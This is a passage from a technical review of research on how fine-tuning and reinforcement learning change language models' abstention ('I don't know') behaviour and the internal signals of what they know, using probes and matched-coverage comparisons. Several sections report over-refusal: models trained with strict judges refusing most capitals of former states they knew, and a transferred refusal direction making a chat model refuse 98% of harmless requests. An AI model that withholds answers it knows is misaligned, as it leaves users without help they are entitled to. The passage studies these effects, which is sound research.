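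Mentioning a word in a prompt can also make a model more likely to repeat it. The Olmo test did not include an unrelated word as a control, so part of the increase may have nothing to do with abstention. This effect could explain why the probability rose in the base model too.

The next comparison was between the problems on which the model abstained unnecessarily and those it got wrong even without the "Unknown" option. The probability of "Unknown" was almost the same for both groups. A model with a good abstention signal should give "Unknown" a higher probability on the problems it can't solve, so this looks like a shift in the threshold for abstaining that carries little information about which problems the model can solve.

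But the test used only the probability of "Unknown", and the model's choice depends on how that compares with the probabilities of "True" and "False", so the same value can lead to abstention on one problem and a wrong answer on another. Earlier studies also found that the logit lens and trained probes often give different results about what the activations contain. A probe trained to separate solvable from unsolvable problems might therefore do so even though the probability of "Unknown" did not. The task also differs from factual recall, because the model has to work through the premises.

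### Which part of post-training made the difference?

The Olmo comparison has an advantage over an ordinary base–chat pair because it separates supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning. Ling and colleagues conclude that the effect arises mainly from supervised tuning. They suggest that some training examples end in "Unknown" because the problem has no answer and others because it is too hard, so the model learns the same reply for both. The comparison is consistent with this idea but did not vary the number of such examples. The two versions also differed in their training data and every other aspect of their training. And because the reinforcement learning started from the base model, the result doesn't show how reinforcement learning would affect a model after supervised tuning, which is the usual order.

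The supervised version of Llama in Du and colleagues' study has a similar limitation. It comes from Tülu 3, a separate post-training project that started from the same base model, and Meta did not use it as a step towards its own chat model, so differences between the two could come from the data, the amount of training or the later stages. Comparing them can still show what different kinds of post-training have in common. The refusal direction from the Tülu version made Meta's chat model refuse 98% of harmless requests, while the base model's direction hardly affected it. Two separate post-training efforts therefore produced partly interchangeable directions, which makes it less likely that the change was an accident of one dataset.

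Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four Gemma 4 models. The smaller instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" more often than their base versions. The gap narrowed as the models got larger, because the tuned versions abstained less and the base versions abstained more. So a result from one small pair may not hold for a larger pair from the same family.

With released pairs of base and post-trained models, researchers also can't remove one kind of training example and keep the rest. To attribute a change to abstention training, they need copies of one model whose training differs only in the examples or rewards that teach it to abstain.

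## Supervised fine-tuning experiments and the probes run on them

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers choose the training data and can probe the same model before and after training. The most direct probe evidence comes from the reverse of abstention training, where ordinary fine-tuning makes a model stop abstaining and researchers check whether the knowledge-awareness signal has also disappeared.

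### Losing abstention while keeping the signal

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They trained one version by updating every weight and another with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Fine-tuning made the model much more likely to invent answers to questions it should decline.

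The researchers divide honesty into self-knowledge (recognising what one does and does not know) and self-expression (saying so). They argue from two pieces of evidence that fine-tuning damages only self-expression. In terms of the three accounts, the signal would survive and the readout would fail.

They first gave the fine-tuned model abstention training on questions labelled in the style of R-Tuning. Its abstention score rebounded sharply after only 60 weight updates, which they consider too few to rebuild a lost ability. The model probably didn't learn a new detector from nothing that quickly. However, a model can learn very quickly to say "I don't know" more often, whether or not it has a good internal signal of what it knows.

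They then trained linear probes on the model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, a dataset that includes questions with false premises. Probes refitted on the fine-tuned model had high AUROCs at every layer, as did frozen probes from the model before fine-tuning. The frozen probes are stronger evidence because they show that the same directions still separate the two groups. The paper's main text describes the AUROCs as high and plots them by layer, but gives no values and doesn't test whether they rose or fell. The results are therefore better evidence that the signal survived fine-tuning than that it stayed the same.

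FalseQA is also a poor test of whether a model can recognize what it doesn't know. A question such as "How many eggs does a cow lay in a year?" (an invented example) has a premise that contradicts common sense, which the model can detect from the text and what it knows about cows. But to abstain when asked for an obscure player's birthplace, it has to detect that it lacks the fact. A probe could do well on FalseQA by detecting implausible wording, and fine-tuning on HotpotQA probably wouldn't remove the model's ability to recognize such wording.

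### Did the recovered model discriminate better?

The paper reports two behavioural measures. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are on unanswerable questions. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. F1 alone can mislead, because a model that refuses everything scores 66.7 if half the questions are unanswerable. One baseline, for example, has an F1 of 67.1 on FalseQA but a refusal gap of only 2.3 points.

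The two measures together are enough to estimate the refusal rates. Let *u* be the share of unanswerable questions refused and *a* the share of answerable questions refused. If the two kinds of question are equally common, then

F1 = 2*u* / (1 + *u* + *a*)  and  gap = *u* − *a*

Solving for *u* and *a* gives the approximate refusal rates in the table, from which we can calculate the sensitivity *d′*. The restored model in the last row comes from Shi and colleagues' repair method.

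| Model, tested on FalseQA | F1 | Refusal gap | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 56.5 | 23.3 points | 50% | 26% | 0.62 |
| After abstention training | 68.6 | 20.9 points | 86% | 65% | 0.70 |
| After neuron restoration | 68.3 | 17.6 points | 89% | 71% | 0.66 |

Sensitivity barely changed, so most of the gain in F1 came from a threshold shift. The recovered models refused many more unanswerable questions, but they also refused about two thirds of the answerable ones. This estimate assumes an even split between the two kinds of question, which is plausible because the baseline scored near 67.

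The results varied between tests. On questions about non-existent concepts, neuron restoration raised the refusal gap from 13.8 to 35.8 points and, by the same calculation, *d′* from 0.57 to 1.01. Abstention training reduced that gap to 8.9 points, though it nearly doubled F1. Averaged over all five tests, abstention training raised F1 from 52.0 to 70.6 but the refusal gap only from 31.1 to 33.4 points.

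### Restoring selected neurons

If fine-tuning damages only the readout, repairing a small part of the model might be enough. Shi and colleagues measured how much each neuron matters for abstention and for the HotpotQA task, using the average squared gradient of each training loss. With *s*(hon) and *s*(task) as the two scores, they ranked neurons by

*r* = *s*(hon) × log [*s*(hon) / *s*(task)]

The method ranks a neuron high if it matters a lot for abstention and less for the task. It selects the top half of the neurons in each layer, then keeps only the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most. It resets the neurons selected in those layers to their values from before fine-tuning and adjusts them to work with the neurons that remain fine-tuned. The method changes 20% of the parameters and uses 256 examples, half for abstention and half for the task.

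According to the paper, this recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty. The main results table doesn't show how that share was calculated because it omits the model before fine-tuning. In that table, average F1 over the five tests rose from 52.0 to 72.8 and the refusal gap from 31.1 to 42.6 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.65% to 30.30%.

The repair does not show that these neurons control only the expression of uncertainty. When the researchers chose neurons at random but kept the adjustment step, average F1 rose to 65.4, achieving about two thirds of the full gain. The adjustment uses the abstention examples, so it may account for much of the improvement. Resetting neurons in 40% of the layers could also restore part of the signal, but the main text reports no probe of the restored model.

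### When the separation disappears

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, found that fine-tuning on new facts can remove the visible separation between known and unknown questions along with the abstentions. They tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which both abstained appropriately on unfamiliar questions beforehand. They fine-tuned the models on one of three sets of facts:

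- PISTOL: 20 invented contracts between companies with names such as "Wnzatj SAS", with 20 questions about each contract.
- TOFU: 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each.
- Real-world news: events from January to June 2025, after the models' training data ended.

The main behavioural test used 187 unverifiable questions, such as one asking for the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". Human judges counted a reply as an abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to the content of the question. After full fine-tuning, the abstention score was zero for both models on all three sets of facts. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025, the original Llama model replied that it had no information about such an announcement. The version fine-tuned only on PISTOL replied that it was a 14-year-old boy's.

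To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They calculated these directions from activations for the unverifiable questions, then projected activations for other questions onto them. Before fine-tuning, activations for questions about well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, were clearly separate from those for the PISTOL and TOFU questions. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, all three groups overlapped. Fine-tuning with LoRA also reduced the separation.

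Some of this overlap is appropriate, because the model had learned the PISTOL facts and could now answer those questions. The overlap is a problem for the TOFU questions, because the model still didn't know the invented authors, but in the plot its activations for these questions were no longer separate from those for familiar facts.

Shen and colleagues suspected that abstention disappears because fine-tuning moves the activations too far. They give an upper limit on how much abstention can change:

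|*A*(after) − *A*(before)| ≤ *L* × ‖*W*‖ × average ‖*h*(after) − *h*(before)‖

Here *A* is the model's average tendency to abstain on unknown questions, *h* is the final activation vector, *W* is the matrix that turns *h* into scores for the next token, and *L* limits how sharply *A* can respond to those scores. A large drop in abstention therefore requires a large change in the final activations. But these activations come after most of the readout, so they would also change if the signal in earlier layers stayed the same and only its effect on the reply changed.

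Their own method, SEAT (Sparse Entity-Aware Tuning), limits the movement in two ways. It freezes a random 80% of the parameters. It also replaces the name in each training example with an invented one and penalises the model if its predictions for the altered example differ from the original model's. For Llama trained on PISTOL, the human-judged abstention score was 0.954 with both parts, 0.806 with freezing alone and 0.630 with the name penalty alone. With SEAT, the known and unknown questions were again separate in the plots.

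### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments used different measures, and this alone could explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues trained probes to find the direction that best separated known from unknown questions. Shen and colleagues plotted activations along the directions of greatest variation, which need not separate the two groups. If the groups lay three standard deviations apart along one direction, but activations varied ten times as much along several others, a plot of the most variable directions could show one mixed cloud, while a probe would reach an AUROC of about 0.98. The main plots in the SEAT study also show only the final layer, whereas the probes covered every layer. The lack of visible separation in the plots is therefore weaker evidence of a lost signal than it appears.

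The difference could also be real and come from the training data. HotpotQA asks about real subjects, while PISTOL repeatedly gives confident answers about companies with strange names, so the model could learn that an unfamiliar name is no reason to abstain. The name penalty supports this explanation, because it raised the abstention score from zero to 0.630 without restricting which weights could change. It kept the model's behaviour steady on new names in familiar kinds of sentence, where learning this from PISTOL would harm abstention most. The evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show whether the signal or the readout changed.

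The two studies also tested different kinds of unknown. A model can detect false premises from common sense, so the relevant signal has little to do with whether it recognises a name. The invented companies and authors test name recognition, which fine-tuning on invented names could change directly. Neither study used real but obscure facts, which abstention training usually targets.

No experiment changed these factors one at a time. The obvious next step would be to run frozen and refitted probes on the PISTOL-trained models, using questions about real obscure people. A high score from a refitted probe would still need checking, because refitted probes can also detect the effects of the fine-tuning.

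### R-Tuning and the idea of better hidden states

Neither study aimed to measure how abstention training changes the signal in a model that still abstains. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) started from base models (OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B), which are a cleaner starting point than a chat model. Its main recipe keeps the correct answer for every question and adds "I am sure" if the model answered correctly before training, or "I am unsure" if it did not. Later studies usually compare against a different version. A variant in the paper replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

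This difference may explain why R-Tuning had an abstention score of only 0.005 on Llama in the SEAT study, after training on PISTOL. The judges required a clear admission of ignorance, and a model that gives an answer and then says it is unsure has still answered.

The R-Tuning study uses average precision (AP) to evaluate how well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. It sorts the answers from most to least confident, calculates the share of answers that are correct down to each correct answer, and averages those shares. R-Tuning had a higher AP than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 0.3 to 16.9 points. But AP also rises with accuracy, and a random ranking has an AP about equal to the model's accuracy, so a higher AP can mean more correct answers, a better ranking or both.

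The most relevant result for signal sharpening comes from a version that needs no correct answers to identify uncertain questions. The researchers asked the model each training question 10 times and calculated the entropy of its answers, which is high when the answers vary. They labeled the half with the highest entropy "unsure" and the rest "sure". In all 12 comparisons, the model trained on these labels had a higher AP than an ordinarily fine-tuned model that answered each test question 10 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence.

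The result surprised the researchers, because an estimate learned from training questions should be less accurate than one measured on the test question. They suggest that learning to predict uncertainty adds information about confidence to the hidden states. This is an early statement of the signal-sharpening account, but they tested it only through the model's outputs, which became more accurate and better calibrated. The higher accuracy could account for some of the gain in AP. Voting among 10 answers also ranks questions coarsely, because it can produce only 10 different confidence values.

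Models trained with R-Tuning also refused 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions in three tests, including FalseQA. The original models refused 2% to 28%, even when told they could decline. The tests don't include refusal rates on matching answerable questions, so the results don't show whether training made the models better at using their internal signals of not knowing or just less willing to answer.

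*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) built a set of "I don't know" examples and also used preference pairs, in which one reply to a question is marked as better than another. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, two methods that used such pairs raised the average refusal gap to 37.4 and 39.9 points, compared with 33.4 for imitation alone, while F1 stayed almost the same. This suggests that preferences improved discrimination somewhat more than imitation alone did, but the experiments included no probes to show where in the model the improvement came from.

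### Choosing the training questions with a probe

An and colleagues call their method GeoDe, short for Geometric Denoising. It keeps only the quarter of the training questions farthest from a probe's dividing line, which they measure as:

distance = |*w*·*h* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

GeoDe trained the model to answer questions on one side of the line and to say "I don't know" to those on the other. Because the training targets came from the model's existing activations, succeeding at this task requires the model to act on a signal it already has. GeoDe is therefore closer to deliberately improving the readout of that signal than to sharpening the signal itself.

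The reliability score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, so a model can't score well by always answering or always abstaining. The answering F1 rewards the model for still answering the questions it knew and for not giving wrong answers. The abstention F1 rewards it for abstaining on unknown questions and only on those. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct with a probe at the last token of the question. Probe-Tuning also uses the probe's labels but does not remove questions near the line.

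| Test set | R-Tuning | Probe-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |

On TriviaQA, the answering score rose from 77.3 to 80.9 and the abstaining score from 71.6 to 73.7. The rise in both suggests more than a trade of errors for abstentions, though the researchers did not compare the models at matched coverage. With Qwen3-8B, GeoDe beat R-Tuning by smaller margins of 0.5 to 2.9 points.

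The researchers divided the training questions into ten groups by distance from the probe's decision boundary and measured how well the probe separated known from unknown questions in each. In the nearest group, the AUROC was below 0.6, close to chance. They interpreted this region as a "gray zone" in which the model's beliefs are ambiguous. But a probe is least certain near its boundary by construction, so the low score shows only that this probe can't separate those questions. Another probe or layer might do better.

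Training on the nearest questions also did less harm than the low AUROC might suggest. With the same number of examples, Qwen3-8B had a reliability score of 77.6 on TriviaQA after training on the farthest quarter of questions, 74.6 after a middle quarter and 73.2 after the nearest. R-Tuning scored 75.0 and its stricter variant 76.2. Choosing questions well helps, but a model can learn most of the behaviour from poor labels, as we would expect if it already has a usable signal.

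In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of known questions in a training set of 20,000 examples and found that the training data directly sets the threshold. A higher share of known questions raised both accuracy and the rate of hallucination. A model trained on more "I don't know" examples was more cautious in general, so it gave fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

An and colleagues say that GeoDe leads to "sharper knowledge boundaries", but their evidence is behavioural. They used probes to choose the training questions and did not compare the signal before and after training. In one of two case studies in the appendices, Qwen3-8B was given background passages and asked who Anakin Skywalker was. After a misleading passage, the probe's confidence fell from 0.983 to 0.591, and the model answered "Jake Lloyd", the name of an actor who played him. That score still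 favoured answering, so better use of the probe's signal would not have prevented the error.

### Training through the features

The strongest case that fine-tuning can improve the signal comes from Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They trained models to estimate the probability that a given answer is correct, using about 20,000 graded answers. They compared three methods:

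- Probe: a small neural network reads the activations of the last layer, and the language model stays frozen.
- LoRA: the same network, but training can also change the activations through added weights.
- LoRA + Prompt: training with added weights, but the model itself answers a written question about whether the answer is correct.

The experiments used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, along with the chat version of each. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, a probe trained on frozen activations beat methods that needed no training. On an open-ended version without answer options, good results required training that could change the activations. Probes trained on multiple-choice questions transferred poorly to open-ended ones, but LoRA + Prompt transferred well enough to beat a probe trained directly on open-ended questions. About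 1,000 graded examples were nearly as useful as 20,000.

If the frozen activations had made the information fully available, training through the model should have added little. The added weights must therefore have made correctness easier to read from the last-layer activations, which is signal sharpening at that layer. However, the probe used only the last layer, and earlier layers may already have held the information, which the added weights then carried forward. In that case, a probe of all layers would find the same signal before and after fine-tuning, and the change would count as readout improvement rather than sharpening.

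Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the training had taught the model to judge if an answer is right or only to recognize which topics tend to produce errors. They replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels for whether the model had been right, so only the question could help predict the label. A model trained on this data did about as well as a frozen probe but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. The full method therefore learned something about how answers match questions, while the frozen probe did no better than it could have using only topic and difficulty.

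Further tests make it less likely that the improvement was in self-knowledge. Classifiers that used general-purpose sentence embeddings, in which a separate model represents text as numbers, did about as well as the frozen probes. Mistral 7B was also better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. A model can grade another model's answers using its own knowledge of the subject, without any signal of what the other model knows. The results are at least as consistent with the model learning to grade answers better as with it learning its own limits.

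The estimator also takes a finished answer as input, which a model that abstains directly doesn't yet have when it decides. The system uses separate weights to answer and to estimate uncertainty, so the answering model doesn't change. The researchers would like to use one set of weights for both, but note that the correctness labels would then shift during training.

The size of the improvement is clear in some tests and uncertain in others. On 62 easy programming problems, unlike anything in the training data, LoRA + Prompt raised the AUROC from 0.662 to 0.851 for Mistral 7B and from 0.569 to 0.800 for LLaMA-2 7B. But these AUROCs depend on how the models ranked small numbers of correct answers, 17 for Mistral and only two (3.2% of the problems) for LLaMA.

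Later work on abstention has not repeated this comparison with the abstaining model. The closest behavioural test is a fine-tuning experiment by Cheang and colleagues, where the trained model declined to answer about as often when it would have been confidently wrong as when it would have been right. That result limits how much we should expect ordinary abstention data to sharpen the internal signal, though the experiment measured replies rather than activations.

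### When training changes what the model knows

All these recipes sort questions into known and unknown before training, but fine-tuning can change which group a question belongs in. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) treats this as a cause of over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it can answer. Its method, CRaFT, first records whether the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model in a preliminary round called a rehearsal and tests the same questions again. The difference between the two tests gives the knowledge flow, an estimate of how fine-tuning changes the correctness and certainty of each answer. CRaFT uses the first test's results and the flow to choose examples for the real abstention training, which starts from the initial model.

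The model gets some questions wrong at first but would get them right after the rehearsal. The usual method labels these questions "I don't know", so the model learns to decline them even though the same training is making the answers available to it. It also learns to abstain when the internal pattern behind such questions appears, which can lead it to abstain on similar questions it already knew.

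Outdated labels also distort probe scores, as in the earlier example where the model learned five new answers. Refitting the probe with new labels avoids this, but part of any improvement may then come from easier questions. CRaFT's rehearsal only estimates how the labels will change. Reinforcement learning grades replies from the current model throughout training, so its labels are updated as the model's knowledge changes.

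## Reinforcement learning experiments that pay for "I don't know"

A model may hallucinate less after reinforcement learning because of any of the changes described earlier, from a threshold shift to newly learned facts. To narrow down the cause, researchers can measure how well the model's uncertainty before this training could be used to choose which questions to answer. If the trained model chooses no better, it has probably learned to use information it already had. Two teams made this comparison in 2026 with different prompts and measures of uncertainty, and their results largely agree.

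### Training compared with a vote among 32 samples

Yue and Vance carried out 814 training runs, 417 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 397 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each run used 750 short factual questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open for training and about 750 others for testing. Under the reward described earlier, "I don't know" earned half as much as an answer the grader accepted. The runs differed mainly in the grader:

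- Answer key: a program compares the reply with the reference answers.
- Strong judge: Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger model, grades the reply without seeing a reference answer.
- Judge with the reference: a 9-billion-parameter model grades the reply with the right answer in view.
- Judges without a reference: five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters grade the reply using only their own knowledge.
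- The model's own vote: there is no judge or answer key. The researchers sample 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agree, training rewards that answer, right or wrong. Otherwise it rewards only "I don't know".

The researchers then scored the trained models on new questions with the same reward, this time based on whether the answers were actually correct. An answer counted as correct if it matched the answer key or if Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted it in a separate check. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a model that always abstains gets 50.

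They compared each trained model with the untrained model plus a voting rule. The rule samples 32 answers to each test question and abstains on the questions where the fewest samples agree with the model's usual answer. It abstains on as many questions as the trained model does, so both answer the same number. The table splits the difference in score into two parts. "Changed answers" is the number of wrong answers that training made right, minus the number of right answers it made wrong. "Choice of questions" is the gain or loss from abstaining on different questions than the rule does.

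| Grader during training | Changed answers | Choice of questions | Total difference from the vote rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.12 | −1.01 | −0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.50 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Judge with the reference | +0.85 | −0.07 | +0.96 |
| The model's own vote | −0.26 | −1.18 | −1.42 |

The totals also include up to 0.2 points from questions the untrained model left unanswered. For the strong judge and the judge with the reference, the 95% intervals include zero, and the models trained with the answer key scored below the rule in all six combinations of model and dataset. The trained models did not choose which questions to answer better than the vote did in any row. Training with graders that had the correct answers changed some of the models' answers, which added 0.4 to 1.2 points compared with training on the model's own vote.

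The trained models abstained on some confident errors, which are the hardest to detect. Among wrong answers that at least 20 of the 32 samples agreed on, models trained with the answer key dropped 45%, compared with 26% for the rule. But they also dropped 22% of the confident right answers, compared with 16% for the rule, and there were about six times as many of those. For every 19 more errors they dropped than the rule did, they therefore lost about 36 more right answers. The models trained on their own vote showed the same pattern, although that grader had no information about which confident answers were wrong. A model with a new signal for confident errors should have dropped them while losing fewer right answers.

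### What the untrained model's activations already contained

The vote needs 32 samples, while the trained model decides in a single pass. Training might have made that pass more informative, or the information might already have been there. To test this, Yue and Vance fitted a linear probe to the untrained model's activations at the last token of the prompt, in layers 16 and 24. They used the 750 training questions, labelled by whether the model's usual answer was right. They turned the probe into an abstention rule that answers when the predicted chance of being right is at least one half.

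| Score on new questions | Qwen, PopQA | Qwen, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA | Llama, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65.3 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| Model trained with the answer key | 71.4 | 69.3 | 83.7 | 81.0 |
| Untrained model with the probe rule | 71.6 | 69.6 | 83.4 | 81.3 |
| Untrained model with the vote rule at its best cut | 73.5 | 71.3 | 84.9 | 83.4 |
| Perfect choice of when to abstain | 79.2 | 80.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 |

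The probe rule came within 0.4 points of the trained model in all four cases. The information the trained model uses was therefore already available in one pass, before the first word of the reply. A better signal could still help, because the trained models scored 6 to 11 points below a perfect choice.

On NQ-open the probe rule scored four to six points higher than the trained models, but this gap is weaker evidence about the signal because the probe and the models learned from different labels. The models learned from the dataset's answer key, which accepts only short reference strings and rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that the separate check counted as right. The probe learned from the checked labels.

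The own-vote runs are further evidence that training mostly teaches a model to use its existing uncertainty. Over the six combinations, these models scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. Qwen on TriviaQA was the exception, scoring 3.4 points worse with its own vote because it is overconfident. Its answers there are right half the time only when 29 of 32 samples agree, compared with 8 to 23 in the other cases. A threshold of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the model learned to answer nearly everything. Raising the threshold to 27 closed the gap. The model's uncertainty still ranked the questions usefully, but the researchers needed some labelled questions to set the threshold.

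These scores do not rule out signal sharpening, because Yue and Vance probed only the untrained models. The trained models' activations could have become more informative without this being visible in the replies. But the results show that sharpening isn't needed to explain the improvement.

### Choosing answers by confidence instead of training

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for TruthRL. They used this reinforcement learning method themselves to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three datasets for each. Unlike the short-answer models in the previous study, these models reasoned in writing before answering.

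Their split between answering ability and distinguishing ability, described earlier, comes from a formula. If a model answers a share *c* of the questions, its error rate on those answers is

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*(ans) − [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × *G*(dis)

*r*₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*(ans) is the answering ability, as a share of the questions answered, and *G*(dis) is the distinguishing ability, the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. In the first example in this report, the model knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions. After a threshold shift, it gave 46 right answers and 9 wrong ones. It withheld the other 45, 31 of which would have been wrong, so *G*(dis) is 0.69. With *r*₀ = 0.4 and *c* = 0.55, the formula gives 0.73 − 0 − 0.56, or about 0.16, which matches the 9 errors in 55 answers.

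The researchers compared TruthRL with the starting model, withholding the starting model's least confident answers until it answered the same share of questions as TruthRL. When they measured confidence by the average log-probability of the answer, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, calculated from ten sampled answers, the figure was 84.6%, and for TruthRL it was 84.3%. TruthRL's advantage in choosing when to abstain therefore disappeared when the researchers measured the starting model's uncertainty with semantic entropy.

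At matched coverage, TruthRL still had a lower average error rate (26.9%) than the starting model with semantic entropy (31.3%). According to the formula, the difference comes from better answers. To check this, the researchers trained each starting model with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, so that training never favoured abstention. They then withheld its least confident answers, using a probe fitted to the trained model, and the error rate was 26.0%. This method had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards. Its advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where its average error rate was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.30 points higher.

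The researchers excluded questions for which any method gave an invalid output, such as a reply in the wrong format. Most of these outputs came from the starting models, so the exclusion slightly favours them. It affects the comparison of error rates more than the comparison of how well the models choose which answers to withhold.

The size of the abstention reward had little influence on the threshold, except at the lowest value tested, −1, where abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer and Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything. Raising the reward to −0.9 sharply reduced the share of questions answered, and further increases up to 0 changed it little or inconsistently. By the earlier formula, the break-even chance of being right at −0.9 is 5%, so a model that maximised its expected reward would have abstained only on nearly hopeless questions. Instead, the model learned a general habit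 of abstaining, which the reward triggered but did not finely control.

### A category the model knows and refuses

The averages compared so far can hide large errors on particular kinds of question. Yue and Vance found such errors on the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. They wrote questions about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and of all 65 present-day ones.

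The researchers made the judges that graded without a reference answer stricter, because at their default setting they accepted so many answers that the models learned not to abstain. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At this setting, the Qwen judge required a probability of correctness above about 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it gave a probability of 0.96. After training with this judge, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known and 1% of the present-day ones.

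Strictness alone explains part of this. When the researchers used the answer key with random rejections, chosen so that the models abstained about as often overall, Llama refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen refused 19%. The rest came from a few training examples, the 12 questions about former-state capitals that the untrained model answered correctly. The Qwen judge rejected 11 of Llama's answers to them. To test the influence of these examples, the researchers replaced a live judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another judge and changed only the verdicts on these 12 answers.

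| Former-state training answers rejected | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect also occurred with a more lenient list that accepted as many answers as the answer key does. With this list, Llama abstained on 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and on 90% when it rejected them all. In both cases it abstained on only 6% to 8% of ordinary test questions.

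The test that blocks "I don't know" showed that the models still had most of the answers. When a model refused, the researchers blocked the first token of its refusal and had it reply again, up to five times in case it refused in other words. Across four judges at the strictest setting, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused to answer about, and Qwen for 90%. The answer was the same as before training in 89% of cases for Llama and 85% for Qwen.

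This change fits none of the three accounts of abstention training. Llama refused questions it had answered correctly in all 32 samples, such as the capital of the Roman Empire. A threshold shift would have removed the least certain answers first, and a better readout would have kept these answers. The readout became worse, because Llama abstained based on the kind of question instead of what it knew. The experiment does not show whether the knowledge-awareness signal for those questions also changed, since a correct forced answer shows only that the model retained the fact.

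The model's refusals after abstention training were mostly predictable from its activations before that training, which suggests that the new habit uses information the model already had. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the earlier activations to predict a judge's verdicts on the training questions. On new questions, this probe predicted the trained model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.93 over 122 runs. A probe that used no information about the judge reached 0.90.

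Models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and models trained with equally strict random rejections withheld 26.6. The judges changed which answers the model withheld but hardly changed the total. A study that measured only accuracy and the abstention rate could therefore make a model look well behaved even though it no longer answered a whole category of questions.

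### Facts that training loses or brings within reach

Blocking "I don't know" also tests whether abstention training damages the model's knowledge more generally. Models trained with the answer key, the strong judge or the judge with the reference had forced-answer accuracy within half a percentage point of the untrained model's. On the questions that the answer-key models refused, 22.5% of their forced answers were right, against 22.0% of the untrained model's. Training had not removed right answers or hidden many more of them.

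The four collapsed runs described earlier, which used Qwen on NQ-open with its faulty answer key, were an exception. Their accuracy on forced answers fell from 26.0% before training to 4.4%. In 45% of the forced replies, the model never reached an answer. About 8% of the other replies were right, so missing answers explain only part of the fall. The models may have lost the facts, or training may have damaged the computation that retrieves them. Blocking a phrase cannot distinguish these explanations, but a probe for the answers might.

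Whether the other runs preserve knowledge also depends on the training method. All the main runs penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Without this penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 74.9% to 38.6% in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

Training can also help a model retrieve facts it previously got wrong. After training with one judge from the OLMo family, Llama began answering NQ-open questions in full sentences, which made its answers about twice as long. Of the questions it answered, it got right over a third of those it had previously got wrong, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. The researchers read 14 of the new answers and found that most were real corrections of a year or place, while a few were right only by a generous standard. The model had learned a form of answer that it could use on any question, which fits Ruscio and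 Thompson's finding that a model may retrieve a fact in one format but not another.

Better access to facts may also explain why Zhang and colleagues saw answers improve more than Yue and Vance did. In Zhang and colleagues' nine settings, training for accuracy alone raised accuracy on new questions by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Their models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 questions, compared with Yue and Vance's 750, reasoned before answering, and had a much weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. The study did not test these differences separately. Any of them could make a fact easier to retrieve, so a question that was unknown before training would count as known afterwards.

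### Why the reward tends to move a shared threshold

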